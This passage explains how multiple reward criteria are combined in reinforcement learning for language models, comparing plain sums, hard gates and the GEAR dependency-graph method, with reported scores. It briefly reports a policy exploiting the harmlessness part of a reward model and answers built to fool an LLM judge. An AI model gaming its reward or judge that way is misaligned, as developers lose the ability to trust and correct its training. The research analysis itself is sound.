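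Suppose accuracy is a strong prerequisite for evidence, the two have equal weights, and an answer scores 0.3 on accuracy and 0.9 on evidence. A plain sum gives 0.60. GEAR reduces the evidence score to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), about 0.40, which lowers the total to 0.35. A hard gate sets the evidence score to zero, which lowers the total to 0.15.

For two criteria, multiplying out the formula gives w₁p₁ + 0.2w₂p₂ + 0.8w₂p₁p₂ before the division, which is a weighted sum with one interaction term. The graph determines which of the possible terms are included, and the type of link determines their size, so nobody has to fit them.

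Lv and colleagues trained two models with each kind of reward, three times each, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The graph helps only if its links are the right ones. On the medical test, the proper graph scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 55.8 for a graph with randomly rearranged links. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. These results are the best evidence so far that modelling dependencies between criteria improves a trained policy.

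Rewording the criteria can achieve much of the gain without a new formula. Lv and colleagues also wrote the conditions into the criteria themselves, so that a criterion might ask whether the answer uses evidence and gets the facts right, and then added the scores as usual. Averaged over both models, this scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR, so rewording achieved just over half the improvement. Decision analysts have long used the same remedy of choosing better attributes.

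GEAR also withholds deserved credit. Where the judge considered both a criterion and its prerequisite met, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, and hard gates kept 19%. On cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% and hard gates kept 23%. GEAR can't represent criteria that substitute for each other, and if the graph lacks a link between a criterion and its prerequisite, the false credit remains. Reviewers found 91.7% of a sample of links valid, but they didn't check for links missing from the graphs.

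### One overall score

A reward model trained on comparisons of whole answers doesn't need a rule for combining attributes. It can learn any interaction that shows up in the judges' choices, as long as a single scale fits those choices. For rubrics, a judge that read all the criteria and gave one score did better than a plain sum in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments and in the medical experiments.

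A single reward model gives the developer less control than separate heads do. A developer with separate heads can make the policy more careful by raising a weight, but with a single model they have to collect different data and retrain. The mix of data also implicitly weights the objectives. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* reports that Bai and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, found that the policy exploited the harmlessness part, and then changed the share of helpfulness data in response.

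A compromise is to keep the heads and train a small network to combine their scores, as Sprejer and colleagues did. The developer can still monitor each score during training. But a network whose only input is the scores can't recover information the heads don't capture.

### What non-additive rewards cost

Gates and products give the policy less to learn from. If a gate requires eight essential criteria and the policy meets each one independently 70% of the time, only 5.8% of its answers pass. In 62% of groups of eight answers, every answer then scores zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. A plain sum would nearly always give some of the answers different scores. Softer formulas such as GEAR keep more of this signal, which may be why GEAR did better than hard gates with the same graph.

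Multiplying scores instead of adding them makes the reward depend more on the weakest head. A head with a weight of 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1 can't shift a sum by more than 0.1, but a zero from the same head makes a product zero. If a judge wrongly fails each of five essential criteria 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, 23% of flawless answers get zero. Yu and colleagues' trained judge handled 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, which had about three criteria each.

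Wrongly passing a response is more dangerous in training than wrongly failing one, because a policy that fools the gate receives all the reward the gate controls. When Yu and colleagues tested their judge with answers designed to deceive it, its false-positive rate was 18.0% with ordinary code checking the criteria wherever possible, and 21.2% without those checks. An attribute that serves as a gate should therefore have the most reliable head, preferably one that doesn't rely on a language model's judgment.

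Thresholds and strengths replace some of the weights but are no easier to choose. Li and colleagues describe their product as free of the usual trade-off coefficient, but α, which they set to 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat, serves much the same purpose. Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within a group before applying the gate, so whether an answer passes can depend on the other answers. For example, if the gate's threshold is 0.5 and three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, rescaling lowers the middle score from 0.6 to 0.4, and that answer fails.

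Finally, a developer can no longer explain a reward by listing what each attribute contributed. When the total rises during training, the same improvement in one head's score may account for a small part of the rise or most of it, depending on the other heads' scores.
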